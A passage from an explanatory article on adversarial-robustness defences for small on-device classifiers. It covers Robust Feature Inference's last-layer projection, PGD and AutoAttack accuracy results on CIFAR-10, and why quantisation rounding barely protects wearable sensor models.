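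The loss of information may matter more, because the same filter turns the trace (0, 0, 5, 0, 0) into all zeros. A fall or a knock in a bearing can look much like this spike, so an engineer would need to test the filter on the rare events the device is meant to detect.

### Changing the last layer once

*Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) also avoids extra work on the device, by modifying a trained image classifier before installation. It changes only the last layer, which multiplies a list of features φ(x) by a column of weights β_c for each class c. The method assumes that an attacker can most easily exploit directions in which clean features hardly vary, so it removes those directions from the weights.

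1. Run the model on n clean training images and compute Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ, a matrix that records how strongly the features vary together.
2. Find its eigenvectors u₁, u₂, …, which are independent directions in the feature space, and its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, which measure how large the features typically are along each one.
3. For each class, score every direction by λᵢ(β_cᵀuᵢ)² and keep the K directions with the highest scores.
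4. Collect the directions kept for any class as the columns of a matrix U, and replace the weights β with UUᵀβ.

Suppose two features have eigenvalues of 4 and 0.01, and one class gives them weights of 1 and 3. Their scores are 4 × 1² = 4 and 0.01 × 3² = 0.09, so with K = 1 the method keeps the first. On clean data, the second feature is typically about 0.1 and contributes about 0.3 to the output. An attacker who pushes it to 0.5 raises that contribution to 1.5. The projection sets the second feature's weight to zero, so the push has no effect.

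The new weights take up the same amount of space as the old ones. On a data-centre graphics card, one of the networks took 0.2777 ms per image with the change and 0.2760 ms without it. Calculating the new weights requires clean inputs but no labels, and whoever does it must be able to read and replace the last layer's weights.

Singh and colleagues computed their attacks on the modified network, so the attacker takes the defence into account. Multiplying by a fixed matrix doesn't block gradients either. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 8 colour levels. K was 10, the number of classes.

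| Training of the original network | Clean, before → after | Under PGD, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 → 88.5 | 1.0 → 4.4 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.5 → 83.2 | 42.2 → 43.3 |
| Interpolated adversarial training | 91.9 → 91.3 | 44.8 → 47.0 |
| TRADES, another form of adversarial training | 81.2 → 80.7 | 51.9 → 53.5 |

This defence is a poor trade-off for an owner with an ordinary model, because it lowers clean accuracy by almost seven points and still leaves the model wrong on more than 95% of attacked images. A manufacturer that has already trained its model for robustness gains one or two extra points with almost no downside.

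The true gain could be smaller. Singh and colleagues report that accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 59.5% to 60.7% on one stronger adversarially trained model. But AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in the suite, and accuracy under one of those attacks, FAB, was only 60.2%. The AutoAttack figure should therefore be no higher than 60.2%, which limits the gain to 0.7 points unless the two tests used different settings. Under PGD, the adversarially trained network in the table scored 42.2% when attacked directly but only 34.8% on images computed for its modified version, so the direct attack missed many adversarial examples.

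### Sound and motion at this scale

Microcontrollers already run models on signals. *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025), a survey, cites keyword spotters, a radar system that counts people, and a decision-tree system for activity recognition and fall detection. Attack tests on such models are harder to find. Costa and Pinto, like Huckelberry and colleagues, drew on MLPerf Tiny, a standard benchmark with four networks for image and sound tasks, but used only the image networks.

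The closest evidence on signals comes from the larger systems in earlier sections. A low-pass filter protected a power-grid classifier from PGD far less well than diffusion purification did, and feature squeezing was an unreliable detector on industrial sensor data.

Rounding is unlikely to do much better on a wearable. Suppose an 8-bit model receives normalised readings and covers 8 standard deviations on either side of the mean. Each step is then 16/256, or about 0.06 standard deviations. Attacks on time series often change every reading by around 0.1, more than a full step, so rounding would erase none of those changes. A smaller change of 0.01 would still push about one reading in six into the next step, and an attacker who knows the step size could choose which ones.
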